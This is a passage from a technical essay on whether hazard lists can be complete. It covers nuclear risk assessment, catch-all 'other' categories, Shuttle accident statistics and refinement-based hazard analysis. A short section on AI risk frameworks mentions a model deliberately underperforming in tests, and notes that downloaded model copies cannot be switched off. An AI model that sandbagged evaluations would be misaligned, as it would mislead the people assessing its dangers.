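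Screening items one at a time can also hide combinations. Bensi and colleagues point out that analysts usually assess earthquakes, winds and floods separately and may miss how they act together. In an earlier procedures guide, the NRC staff chose not to include earthquakes, floods and fires routinely because the uncertainties were so large. Large uncertainty is a practical reason to postpone an analysis, but it doesn't imply that the omitted risk is small.

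### Unrecognised omissions

Analysts cannot screen or bound scenarios they have not thought of. Some have proposed adding an entry for all remaining scenarios, but the NRC course on NUREG-1855 relies instead on other principles of the NRC's decision process. Besides showing that any increase in risk is small, the plant's owner must maintain safety margins and defence in depth and monitor the plant's performance. The NRC calls such decisions "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because they do not follow from the calculated numbers alone.

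A safety margin is the difference between what equipment can withstand and what engineers expect it to face. A vessel built for much more than its normal pressure may survive a surge from a source nobody listed. Defence in depth means that the plant has several layers of protection, so that one can work if another fails. A containment building can hold back radioactive material whether the fuel overheated because of a burst pipe or for a reason nobody foresaw.

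These measures are useful here because they do not require a complete list, but they help only if the unlisted event leaves enough of the protection intact. A flood can disable both the grid connection and the generators, and a burst steam generator tube can let radioactive material bypass the containment. To decide how large a margin to provide, engineers also need some idea of what could happen.

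Monitoring works best for problems that develop slowly. Inspectors who look in the right place may find corrosion before it makes a hole, even if no analyst predicted it. Monitoring offers little protection against sudden events that show no sign before the accident.

A low calculated risk also leaves some room for omissions. According to Drouin and colleagues, NRC staff require less justification when the calculated risk is about a tenth of the acceptance guideline, and more as it gets closer to the guideline. At exactly one tenth, the omitted risk could be up to nine times the calculated risk without the total exceeding the guideline. This makes small omissions less worrying, but it does not show that the omissions are small. As the flood example shows, a single omission can outweigh everything in the model.

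### New reactor designs

Most commercial reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, and engineers have decades of operating records for them. Developers now want to build reactors cooled by molten salt, gas or liquid metal, with which engineers have far less experience. A list of initiating events written for water-cooled reactors may include events that cannot happen in these designs and omit some that can.

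The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, has called for designers to search for accidents from a blank sheet instead of starting from existing lists. This would reduce the risk that designers adapt old entries and stop when they reach the end. But designers who took the advice too literally would lose knowledge about pumps, valves and human error gained from older reactors. A team could avoid this by searching first and comparing its results with existing lists afterwards. Any event found only on the old lists would help the team judge how thorough its search was.

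The NRC addressed the problem in draft guide DG-1413, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024), which covers how to identify initiating events, work out the sequences that follow and select those that will inform the plant's design and licence. In an earlier version, NRC staff mentioned molten-salt, gas-cooled and fast reactors, and described a comprehensive set of such events as fundamental to safe design. The NRC has since issued the final guide.

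The NRC's older licensing rules, 10 CFR Parts 50 and 52, were written mainly for water-cooled reactors. On 25 March 2026, the agency affirmed 10 CFR Part 53, a new set of rules for reactors of any technology, according to K&L Gates' law firm briefing *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the agency had finished more than a year before its legal deadline. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, but developers can still apply under the older rules. The NRC has also proposed to modernise Parts 50 and 52 and to make matching changes to Part 53.

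Part of the physical argument still applies to the new designs, because energy is conserved and radioactive material has to get past whatever surrounds it. But the definition of core damage is based on solid fuel covered by water. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the salt, so it is normally liquid and no water covers it. The analyst has to start again from the release, identify where the radioactive material is in the new design, and work out which states could let it escape.

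The numerical thresholds may not suit advanced reactors either. Drouin and colleagues based some of theirs on experience with existing reactors and caution that advanced reactors may have lower core damage frequencies. For a new design with a calculated core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, an analyst could leave out an initiating event just below the 10⁻⁸ threshold, even though it would add almost 50% to the total if it always led to core damage.

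## Catch-all hazard categories

An analyst can complete any list of scenarios by adding an entry for everything else. The NRC relies on safety margins and monitoring for scenarios nobody has thought of, but Kaplan and Garrick argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) that a rational risk analysis should include an entry for "other" scenarios. Such an entry can improve an estimate of the total risk. It helps much less with designing safeguards, unless the analyst has already named the hazard and uses "other" only for its causes.

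### The argument for an "other" category

Kaplan and Garrick divide risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how much damage it would do. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is the scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. The risk is the set of all the triplets.

They report a common criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, which runs roughly as follows:

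1. A risk analysis is essentially a list of scenarios.
2. The real list is infinite.
3. Any list that analysts write is finite, and therefore incomplete.
4. So nobody should trust the result, however careful the analysts were, because the danger may lie in a scenario they missed.

Kaplan and Garrick accept this point about risk analysis, but deny that it is a reason not to build reactors. Any alternative, including doing nothing, has its own risks, and an analysis of them would be incomplete too. They conclude that incompleteness cannot favour one option over another. This goes too far, because analysts may have missed more about one option than about the other. Engineers who have run hundreds of plants of one type have had more chances to discover hazards they had missed than the designers of a new type.

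A finite list of scenarios can cover infinitely many events, because each scenario is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every size. Kaplan and Garrick use this to add one more category, sₙ₊₁, defined as every scenario not otherwise on the list, and they call the extended set "logically complete".

They admit that this looks like a trick, but argue that it lets analysts ask what probability to give the category and answer from evidence. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the category has happened yet, because they would have listed any that had. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much weight to give this evidence.

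Suppose that an analyst thinks unlisted accidents happen either once in 100 plant-years or once in 10,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. Then 300 plant-years pass without an unlisted accident. The chance of this is e⁻³, or about 5%, at the higher rate and e⁻⁰·⁰³, or about 97%, at the lower one. The probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to:

> 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.97) ≈ 5%

As with EPRI's reactor records, years without an accident are much weaker evidence about rarer events. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, made the same point about animal experiments. If none of 100 animals falls sick, the experimenter can rule out a high rate of illness but cannot tell how low the rate is.

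The category also needs a figure for damage, which Kaplan and Garrick do not explain how to find. An unlisted scenario might bend a pipe or contaminate a city, and an analyst cannot tell which from the fact that it has not happened. Estimating the damage is easier if the analyst has already fixed the outcome. "All other causes of core damage", unlike "all other accidents", has a definite consequence even though its causes are unknown.

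In 1997 Kaplan still defined risk as the complete set of triplets, but said that analysts want all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, noted that different methods can produce different scenario lists for the same problem. They therefore removed the analyst's list from the definition of risk and treated it as an approximation to a "true" set that does not depend on the method. On this view, adding "other" to a list does not improve the approximation, because it tells the analyst nothing new about the true set.

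### What a designer can derive from "other"

In STPA, a designer turns a hazard into a constraint by reversing it. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation", and engineers can then choose a distance, install equipment to measure it and test whether aircraft keep to it. A catch-all entry such as "some other hazard occurs" becomes "no other hazard may occur", and engineers cannot choose a sensor or write a test for that. They also cannot add a safeguard against a particular cause, because the entry does not specify one.

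Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list of hazards is supposed to define what "unsafe" means for the system. This rule excludes entries such as "the lift is in an unsafe state". They recommend naming the condition instead, such as an aircraft being out of control or too close to another. They report that some teams that broke the rule struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases.

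Leveson and Thomas extend the rule to words such as "unintended" and "accidental", which is stricter than necessary. The truck hazards that Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues printed include unintended acceleration, which engineers can test for by comparing the truck's speed with the driver's use of the pedals. One of Leveson and Thomas's own examples, "nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials", works because engineers know which of the plant's materials are dangerous. A vague word does little harm if people can replace it with a measurement or a list. Nobody can do this for "other", since anything specific enough to measure would deserve its own entry.

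A catch-all is more useful among the causes of a named hazard than in the list of hazards itself. For the gas boiler, "carbon monoxide collects in the rooms for some other reason" leaves the cause open but names the gas, so the owner knows to fit a carbon monoxide alarm. "The boiler harms someone in some other way" doesn't suggest any specific safeguard.

### How people judge "all other problems"

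Analysts often rely on expert judgement to decide how much probability to give a catch-all. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people do this. They used trees with four to eight branches, each showing a type of reason a car might fail to start, and varied which branches people saw and how detailed the branches were.

Heuer (1999) retold the version with experienced mechanics in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA. The full tree had seven branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. One group of mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of these branches.

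Removing a branch from a diagram does not change how often the problems in it occur. If the first group had assigned 40 of the 100 cases to the three missing branches, for example, the second group should have added about 40 cases to "all other problems". In the experiment, the mechanics added only half as many as they should have. In the example, that would mean adding 20 cases and spreading the other 20 over the remaining branches. People who were not mechanics adjusted even less.

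Fischhoff and colleagues measured disagreement between groups, so their result does not show which group was more accurate. The group with the full tree could have overestimated the branches it saw. But both groups were judging the same cars, so at least one must have been wrong. The error was smaller among experts but still present. This is a concern for safety reviews because a reviewer usually sees only the pruned tree.

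Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, distinguished three possible reasons for the error. The first is availability, meaning that people do not think of causes they cannot see on the page. The second is ambiguity, since someone may be unsure whether a cause belongs under "other" or under one of the visible branches. The third is credibility, because people may assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important. The remedy depends on the reason, since clearer labels would help with ambiguity but would not help people think of a missing cause.

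Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around findings of this kind in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A against its alternative B is:

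> P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a mechanic gives "flat battery" and "something else" a support of 30 each. The judged probability of a flat battery is then 30/60, or 50%. If a colleague replaces "something else" with the fuel system, the ignition and the starter motor, the mechanic might give each of them a support of 20, for a total of 60. The judged probability of a flat battery then falls to 30/90, or 33%, although the mechanic has learned nothing about the car. "Other" is the least detailed description on any list, so people will tend to give it too little support.

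A team can correct for this by splitting "other" into smaller parts before estimating it, but the same effect can then make the estimate too high. If an expert never gives any cause less than a 1% chance, a list of 100 independent causes will imply a 63% chance that at least one occurs, even if all of them are almost impossible.

### Estimating the size of the category

Analysts can rely less on judgement if they have records of the system's past behaviour. For a system that has never had an unlisted accident, the simplest method is the rule of three. If n trials are independent and each has probability p of such an accident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians take 3/n as the upper 95% confidence limit on p. After 1,000 flights without an unlisted accident, the limit is 0.3% per flight.

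The limit falls slowly. To show in this way that core damage by unlisted routes occurs less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, engineers would need 30,000 reactor-years without any such damage. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) put the world's total experience with commercial reactors at about 15,000 reactor-years, including three accidents in which cores melted.

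The analyst also has to fix the list before counting occurrences of "other". Kaplan and Garrick point out that "other" has never had an occurrence, because analysts move any scenario that happens onto the list. That practice would keep the count at zero however often surprises occurred. The Space Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews. In 1986, hot gas leaked past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters, and in 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry because foam had punctured its wing during launch. If neither cause had been on the original list, the count for "other" would have been two. Analysts who added each cause after the accident would instead have counted zero in 135 flights, and could have calculated a limit of 3/135, or 2.2%.

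The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses past surprises as evidence about future ones. If N₁ is the number of kinds of outcome that have occurred exactly once in n observations, the estimated probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is:

> N₁ / n

The reason is that N₁ of the n observations, those whose kind occurred only once, would each have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If a plant has recorded 200 incidents and six kinds have happened only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%. For the Shuttle, an analyst could treat each flight as an observation and each cause of a lost crew as a kind of outcome. Two causes occurred once each, so the estimated chance of losing a crew to a cause not yet seen is 2/135, or about 1.5% per flight.

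The Shuttle figure is very rough because it relies on only two accidents. It also assumes that the flights were independent and had the same mix of dangers, although NASA changed the design after each accident. According to Benjamin and colleagues, NASA also stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, which unexpectedly increased debris strikes and raised the total risk to the crew by about 80%.

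The estimate also depends on how staff classify incidents. If the plant's staff filed its six unique incidents together under "miscellaneous", N₁ and the estimate would both fall to zero. EPRI's list of reactor disturbances had such catch-all categories. The method also counts kinds of incidents regardless of severity, so the 3% could consist entirely of minor faults.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, start from the total instead. They define an analysis completeness factor as the probability of failure from known causes divided by the probability of failure from any cause:

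> C = P(known) / P(total)

If a model puts the known causes at 0.1 and the analysts believe that the total is 0.3, the factor is one third. The probability of failure from unknown causes is not simply 0.2, because both kinds of cause can occur together. If they are independent:

> P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known)) = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

Everett and Dezfuli obtained a mean of 0.23 when they treated the inputs as uncertain. They justify treating failures from known and unknown causes as independent by arguing that engineers have investigated the known causes well enough that any unknown ones are probably unrelated. However, they accept that poor safety management could make both kinds of failure more likely.

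The formula can be no more accurate than its figure for the total, which analysts have to get from outside the model. Everett and Dezfuli suggest using the record of similar systems. They say that the best failure rate launch vehicles have historically reached is about 1 in 200, so it is reasonable to doubt that a new one will do better than 1 in 500. If its designers calculate 1 in 5,000 from known causes, there is good reason to think they have missed something. Developers of a system that doesn't closely resemble any earlier one have no such record.

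Everett and Dezfuli also place a separate entry for unknown causes under individual subsystems. This makes the catch-all more useful, because a manager can use an entry such as "subsystem B fails for an unknown reason" to decide where to spend money on tests, even though it does not predict what the tests will find. The entry resembles a diamond in a fault tree, except that they give it a probability.

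The Shuttle shows how large the missing share can be. Analysts later estimated that its first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. Other assessments over the years had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. To estimate what a detailed assessment would have found without the knowledge gained from the two accidents, Benjamin and colleagues replaced the early probabilities for debris strikes and booster failure with the values for the mature Shuttle. They used failure records to make similar comparisons for other launchers.

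| System | Total early risk divided by known early risk | Completeness factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, before the 25th flight | About 5 | 20% |
| Shuttle, before the 87th flight | About 3 | 33% |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 | 10% |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 | 33% |
| Delta rocket | About 1 | 100% |

The differences fit the histories of the programmes. Soviet engineers developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure, while Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system. For a cautious design with familiar technology, the margin is about equal to the known risk. It rises to about four times the known risk for new technology built under significant time pressure by managers who do not put safety first, and up to nine times in the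 worst conditions. They would drop the margin after at least 125 flights or similar cycles of operation, if the risk has levelled off.

These ratios are a useful but imprecise warning. They include risks that engineers knew about but underestimated, as well as risks that nobody had imagined, so they overstate the share that belongs under "other". They also leave out dangers that had not yet appeared when the records ended. Most of the data come from spaceflight, though Benjamin and colleagues also compare the three core-melt accidents, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, with the Reactor Safety Study's prediction of one per 20,000. But that prediction was for American reactors, and one of the accidents was at Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design.

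### Open-ended entries in AI frameworks

AI developers have much less operating history, and some of their frameworks contain open-ended entries. In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding whether its models are too dangerous to develop further or release. The framework had risk levels for four named areas. OpenAI acknowledged that these areas almost certainly did not cover every catastrophic risk and, under the heading "unknown unknowns", committed to keep looking for others.

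The "unknown unknowns" entry was a commitment to search for dangers not yet identified, and it had no risk level of its own. A high enough score for cybersecurity could stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but no test could produce a score for unknown unknowns. The entry could therefore affect a release only after someone had found and named a danger.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. An unknown risk cannot meet these criteria, because nobody can measure a capability that nobody has described. OpenAI also created research categories for dangers that do not yet qualify, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests. The list can therefore include dangers that nobody can measure yet, but only if someone already suspects them.

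The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to assess four named risks and to look for other systemic risks. In looking for these other risks, companies must start from broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and consider what the model can do and how people might use it. They must then analyse each risk they identify and decide whether it is acceptable.

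A duty to search is better than an "other" entry in that it can produce a named risk from which engineers can derive tests and safeguards. Meeting the duty does not show that the search found every risk. A regulator can check whether a company followed the procedure and whether it ignored a danger that outsiders had already described. But the company has some incentive to find few risks, since each one means more work and possibly a delayed release.

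Developers could try to estimate what their lists omit by applying the Good-Turing method to reports of AI incidents. They would have to assume that next year's incidents will come from the same mix as last year's, which is doubtful when new models have new abilities and people keep finding new uses for them.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the cause

Shutting a system down, isolating it or monitoring it can help even if nobody knows the cause of the trouble, as with defence in depth at a nuclear plant. A defender of catch-alls can argue that a realistic probability for "other" gives analysts a reason to pay for such safeguards that the named scenarios alone would not.

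Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of killing its crew through known causes and a further 4% through unknown ones. Engineers can afford either a new valve, which would halve the known risk, or an escape capsule, which would save the crew in 80% of accidents whatever the cause.

| | Risk with neither | Risk with the valve | Risk with the capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known causes only | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
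| Known and unknown causes | 5% | 4.5% | 1% |

If the engineers leave out the unknown causes, the capsule saves only 0.3 percentage points more than the valve, and they might choose the valve because it is cheaper. Including those causes raises the difference to 3.5 percentage points, so the catch-all has affected the design even though nobody derived a constraint from it.

After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this also protected crews against damage from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris. They add that reducing a known risk reduces unknown ones only if the protection is general, unlike a repair aimed at one narrow scenario, like the one to the valve.

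The 80% figure is the weak point in the rocket example. Engineers can estimate how well a capsule works in accidents they understand, but they have to assume that it will work equally well in accidents they have not imagined. An escape system designed for launch would not have saved Columbia's crew, who died during re-entry. The engineers could choose the capsule without knowing what would cause an accident, but they had to know that the hazard was to the crew and that leaving the rocket would make the crew safer.

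Shutdown, isolation and monitoring each work only under certain conditions. Shutdown helps if stopping is safe, which is true of an industrial press but not of an aircraft's engines in flight. A reactor needs cooling even after operators have shut it down. Isolation requires a boundary that the harm has not yet crossed, and monitoring requires someone to decide which measurements should raise an alarm. If someone notices in time that an AI model is misbehaving, the developer can switch it off on its own servers without knowing the cause, but it cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

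## Levels of abstraction and refinement

A catch-all category makes a hazard list complete by covering whatever the analyst has not named. In ontological hazard analysis (OHA), which Ladkin favours, analysts instead start with a vocabulary small enough that they can check everything it can express. They then add detail in small steps. If each step meets certain conditions, a hazard list that was complete for the simple description is also complete for the detailed one.

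### A telephone protocol and a queue

The idea came from telecommunications. In the mid-1990s, Ladkin's group worked with a laboratory in Montreal to verify RLP1, a mobile-phone protocol. Engineers at the time usually thought of properties that a protocol ought to have and proved each one. Ladkin objected that these proofs did not show whether the engineers had thought of all the properties.

His group began with the simplest description of the protocol's purpose. RLP1 has to deliver data reliably and in order, like a first-in-first-out queue. The description needed only a sequence of items, the set they came from, and two operations, one to add an item at one end and one to remove an item from the other. The group then added detail in steps, each simple or even trivial, until it reached the RLP1 algorithm. Dirk Henkel proved by hand, over about 100 pages, that each description was a refinement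 of the one before, meaning that every behaviour of the more detailed description corresponds to one that the less detailed description allows. Everything the algorithm can do therefore corresponds to a behaviour of the queue.

Ladkin concluded that the completeness question now concerned only the first description, which anyone with a little training could check. However, the queue specifies only the order and content of the data. A protocol that delivered every item a day late, or let outsiders read the data, could still be a refinement of it. The proof also covered only the algorithm. The Montreal team checked the implementation separately, against a specification that matched Henkel's last one only informally. Ladkin warned that other systems may not have such a convenient starting point.

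### The steps of ontological hazard analysis

Ladkin adapted this approach to hazards by combining it with HAZOP and an analysis of causes. The analysts work as follows:

1. They choose a very simple description of the system and list all its types of object, their properties and their relations.
2. They enumerate the hazards they can express in this vocabulary. If the possible statements are few, they consider every one. Otherwise, they apply HAZOP's guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to each entry.
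3. They look for the causes of each hazard and for requirements that would prevent it or limit its effects.
4. They add a little detail, which brings in new objects, properties or relations.
5. They define the old terms in the new vocabulary. These definitions are called meaning postulates.
6. They translate the old hazards and requirements into the new vocabulary, look for further ones, and repeat the process.

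Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, set conditions for the first vocabulary. It must allow only a finite number of different statements, few enough for engineers to consider them all. Everyone involved must be able to agree on which statements are safety requirements, and those requirements must be sufficient. They admit that choosing such a vocabulary takes skill and that the method depends on the choice.

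Ladkin (2010), in *OHA-Beispiel* ("OHA example"), works through the start of an analysis of a car's communication bus, the shared wiring that carries messages between sensors, controllers and devices such as brakes. At Level 0, the simplest description, there are three types of object: the bus, the messages, and the network interface controllers that connect devices to the bus. In this vocabulary, Ladkin can define a lost message:

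> Lost = sent, and not received by the intended receiver, and not on the bus

Level 1 divides each message into packets. A meaning postulate then defines a message as "received" once the intended receiver has read all its packets and reassembled them. The analyst can now ask how a single packet might fail to arrive.

The example also has a gap at Level 0. Ladkin notes that a receiver could get a message that nobody sent, and his vocabulary can express this as "received and not sent". But his final hazard table has no such entry, although an unwanted steering command could be as dangerous as a missing one. An analyst using the method can find this hazard by checking the four combinations of sent or not sent and received or not received, but can also skip the check. Ladkin reports that a hazard missed at one level tends to turn up at a later one, but says he has no theoretical grounds for expecting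 this.

### The car bus study

Stuphorn and colleagues describe two larger analyses. In one, of a similar car bus, they started with 14 vocabulary entries and 13 guide words, which gave 14 × 13 = 182 possible deviations. The team judged 59 of these meaningful. The vocabulary then grew over three levels.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Properties | 10 | 31 | 45 |
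| Relations | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of deviations the vocabulary could express | 32.2% | 84.25% | 95.03% |

At Level 0, fewer than a third of the team's deviations could be expressed in the team's vocabulary. For example, "The network has no shielding" needs a word for shielding, which the first 14 entries do not include. The guide words had prompted the engineers to use knowledge from outside the vocabulary, and the engineers then enlarged the vocabulary to match. This is a sensible way to discover hazards, but it differs from fixing a vocabulary and listing every deviation it can express. About 5% of the deviations still could not be expressed at Level 2, so the study does not establish completeness even relative to its final vocabulary.

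The team drew small diagrams of the causes of each deviation, with between one and 11 nodes, and students combined them into a fault tree of about 150 nodes. Its top event, "Problem occurs", is close to a catch-all. Stuphorn and colleagues said they would not necessarily trust this tree, because they meant the exercise only to show that the conversion could be done. They had not checked whether the causes were independent. The tree also omitted specification faults, on the assumption that designers would remove them before building the bus. That is a large assumption, given Ladkin's own point that inadequate requirements often lead to incidents.

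### The train dispatching study

The other study concerns German rules for quiet single-track railways, most of which have no signals. A dispatcher keeps the trains apart by exchanging messages with their crews. The Level 0 vocabulary has two types of object, trains and blocks (sections of track), and three relations: a train is in a block, a train may occupy a block under central responsibility, and, as a special case, a train may occupy a block under local responsibility.

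Stuphorn and colleagues report 256 possible statements at this level. Many were equivalent given what the terms meant, which left a couple of dozen to consider. From these, the analysts selected six safety postulates, and breaking any of them is a hazard. One postulate is that if a train is in a block, no other train may occupy that block under central responsibility.

The figure of 256 fits a single train. Three yes-or-no facts have 2³ = 8 combinations, and a rule that allows some combinations and forbids the rest can take 2⁸ = 256 forms. But three of the six postulates concern two trains, which have six such facts, giving 64 combinations and 2⁶⁴ possible rules. The analysts may have had a good way to reduce this number, but they do not explain it, so a reader cannot repeat the enumeration from the paper.

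The six postulates also allow two trains in the same block if both are there under local responsibility, so the trains could collide without breaking any postulate. The list is therefore complete only if the analysts exclude such collisions from the loss set or assume that local staff prevent them.

The team then refined the description three times.

| Level | Main additions | Safety postulates |
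|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trains and blocks | 6 |
| 1 | Stations and their tracks | 12 |
| 2 | Requests for clearance to travel, replies to them, and known obstructions | 2 new ones |
| 3 | Messages between trains and the dispatcher | The paper lists no new ones |

Level 2 adds two hazards. In the first, two trains have clearance for the same block. In the second, a train has clearance and there is no known obstruction, but the conditions for occupying the block are not met.

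A programmer used the Level 3 description to write code in SPARK, a language based on part of Ada and designed for proofs. The team proved that the descriptions refined one another, that the code satisfied its formal annotations, and that the annotations matched the exchange of messages at Level 3. They did not prove that the six postulates were the right ones, which railway experts still had to judge. Stuphorn and colleagues also list the compiler, the hardware, the communications and human behaviour as remaining sources of risk. This study is better evidence for the method than the car bus study, because its first vocabulary was small enough for people to examine closely.

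### When a complete list carries downwards

Let A be the simple model and D the detailed one. The meaning postulates provide a translation, f, from every state of D to a state of A. For each hazard Hᵢ on the simple list, let H′ᵢ be the corresponding detailed hazard, which holds in a state whenever Hᵢ holds in its translation. The argument has three premises:

- **Completeness:** The list H₁ to Hₙ is complete relative to A and its loss set L.
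- **Behaviour:** Every history that D allows translates into a history that A allows.
- **Loss:** If a loss occurs at time t in a detailed history, a loss in L occurs at time t in the translated history.

The conclusion is that the translated list, H′₁ to H′ₙ, is complete for the detailed model. The proof is short:

1. Take any detailed history in which a loss occurs at time t.
2. By the behaviour premise, A allows the translated history.
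3. By the loss premise, that history contains a loss in L at time t.
4. By the completeness premise, some Hᵢ holds in it at an earlier time u.
5. So H′ᵢ holds in the detailed history at time u, before the loss.

To establish the completeness premise, we have to check the simple list, for example by going through the eight states of the lift. The other two premises depend on a good translation between the models. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gives the example of a screen described as characters and, in more detail, as pixels. A statement about pixels cannot refine a statement about characters until someone specifies which characters the pixels represent. The simple model must also allow its state to stay the same while the detailed model changes. A clock with a seconds display changes 60 times while its hours and minutes change once.

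To satisfy the behaviour premise, engineers have to consider every step the detailed system can take, including steps after a failure. Henkel did this for the RLP1 algorithm, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large trained neural network. The work can take a lot of effort even for conventional software. Ladkin needed a year to learn the formal language he used.

The loss premise can fail because of a careless definition. Suppose the analysts define "train in block" by the position of the locomotive. If the last wagons break away, the block counts as empty once the locomotive has left, and the next train can run into the wagons. The detailed history contains a collision, but its translation shows two trains in different blocks and no loss. Defining the position by every wagon would fix the problem, but the analysts would have to realize that wagons can break away.

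STPA also moves from simple to detailed descriptions, but Leveson and Thomas do not require a proof at each step. John Colley and Michael Butler have combined STPA with Event-B, a formal method in which engineers refine a model in stages and prove that each stage is consistent with the last. Analysts use STPA to find the safety constraints, then write them into the Event-B model. This can help establish the behaviour premise, but it cannot add a loss that the stakeholders left out.

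### New vocabulary and new losses

Each refinement introduces new terms, some of which describe dangers that earlier levels could not express. At Level 0 of the train study, a single train can enter an empty block under central responsibility without breaking any of the six postulates. If it then hits a fallen tree, people may die, but Level 0 has no term for trees or anything else on the track except trains. Because the collision has no counterpart at Level 0, the loss premise fails.

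Level 2 partly fixes this by adding the relation "no obstructions are known", which lets the dispatcher refuse clearance when someone has reported a tree. But the relation describes only what people know, so Level 2 still cannot represent a tree on the track that nobody has reported.

Ladkin's claim that the completeness question concerns only the first description therefore holds only for losses that the first description can express. For other losses, analysts have to ask the question again whenever they add vocabulary. OHA allows for this because its analysts look for new hazards at every level, but the proof of refinement does not identify those hazards.

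### Shared resources

A simple model often treats two functions as separate when they depend on the same equipment. In 2013, battery faults disabled an aircraft's smoke controls because of such a shared dependence. Leveson and Thomas report that the manufacturer had expected a battery cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

Suppose that a simple model has one function that supplies power and another that clears smoke, on the assumption that the second works whenever the first produces smoke. The model excludes any history in which smoke stays in the cabin. The behaviour premise fails because a detailed model that includes the wiring allows such a history. In that model, one fault can both produce the smoke and disable the controls.

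An engineer who attempted the proof would find that it failed, and could then change the design or correct the simple model. This is one of the main benefits of trying to prove refinement. However, the attempt can reveal the problem only if the detailed model includes the shared power supply. If both models leave it out, the proof can succeed even though the aircraft can still fill with smoke.

### Secrecy and the refinement paradox

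Leveson and Thomas allow leaked information as a loss, but a leak may not be visible in any single history. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open by the specification. Someone who sees a 1 cannot be certain that the secret is 1, because the program could have output 1 whatever the secret was.

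If a programmer refines this into a program that always outputs the secret, the behaviour premise holds, because the old program could already do everything the new one can. But anyone who sees a 1 now knows the secret. The history "the secret is 1 and the output is 1" is the same in both programs, but an observer learns the secret from the output only in the new one. A hazard defined as a state within a history cannot capture this difference. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox and trace it to work by Jeremy Jacob in 1988.

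The old program keeps the secret only in the weak sense that its possible outputs do not depend on it. If the program chose its three options with equal probability, and the secret was equally likely to be 0 or 1, an output of 1 would raise the probability that the secret is 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. In the refined program, the same output raises it to 1.

Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of a system's histories. Some hyperproperties don't concern secrecy, such as a limit on mean response time. If a system has two histories with response times of 0.2 seconds and one of 2 seconds, the mean is 0.8 seconds. A refinement that keeps only the slow history has a mean of 2 seconds, so it could break a one-second limit that the original met.

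With a fixed vocabulary, refinement does preserve hyperproperties that stay true when histories are removed from the system. One example is the requirement that a public observer see the same thing whenever the public starting conditions are the same. Removing histories cannot create a pair that violates this requirement. Engineers can therefore choose a secrecy requirement that survives refinement, but this one also forbids harmless randomness that the observer could see.

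A change of vocabulary also causes difficulty. Lamport and Schneider show that a secrecy requirement can translate correctly into a detailed description and still be of little use, because it may not account for all the variables in that description. For instance, splitting messages into packets introduces packet timing, from which an eavesdropper might learn something even if the contents of the messages reveal nothing.

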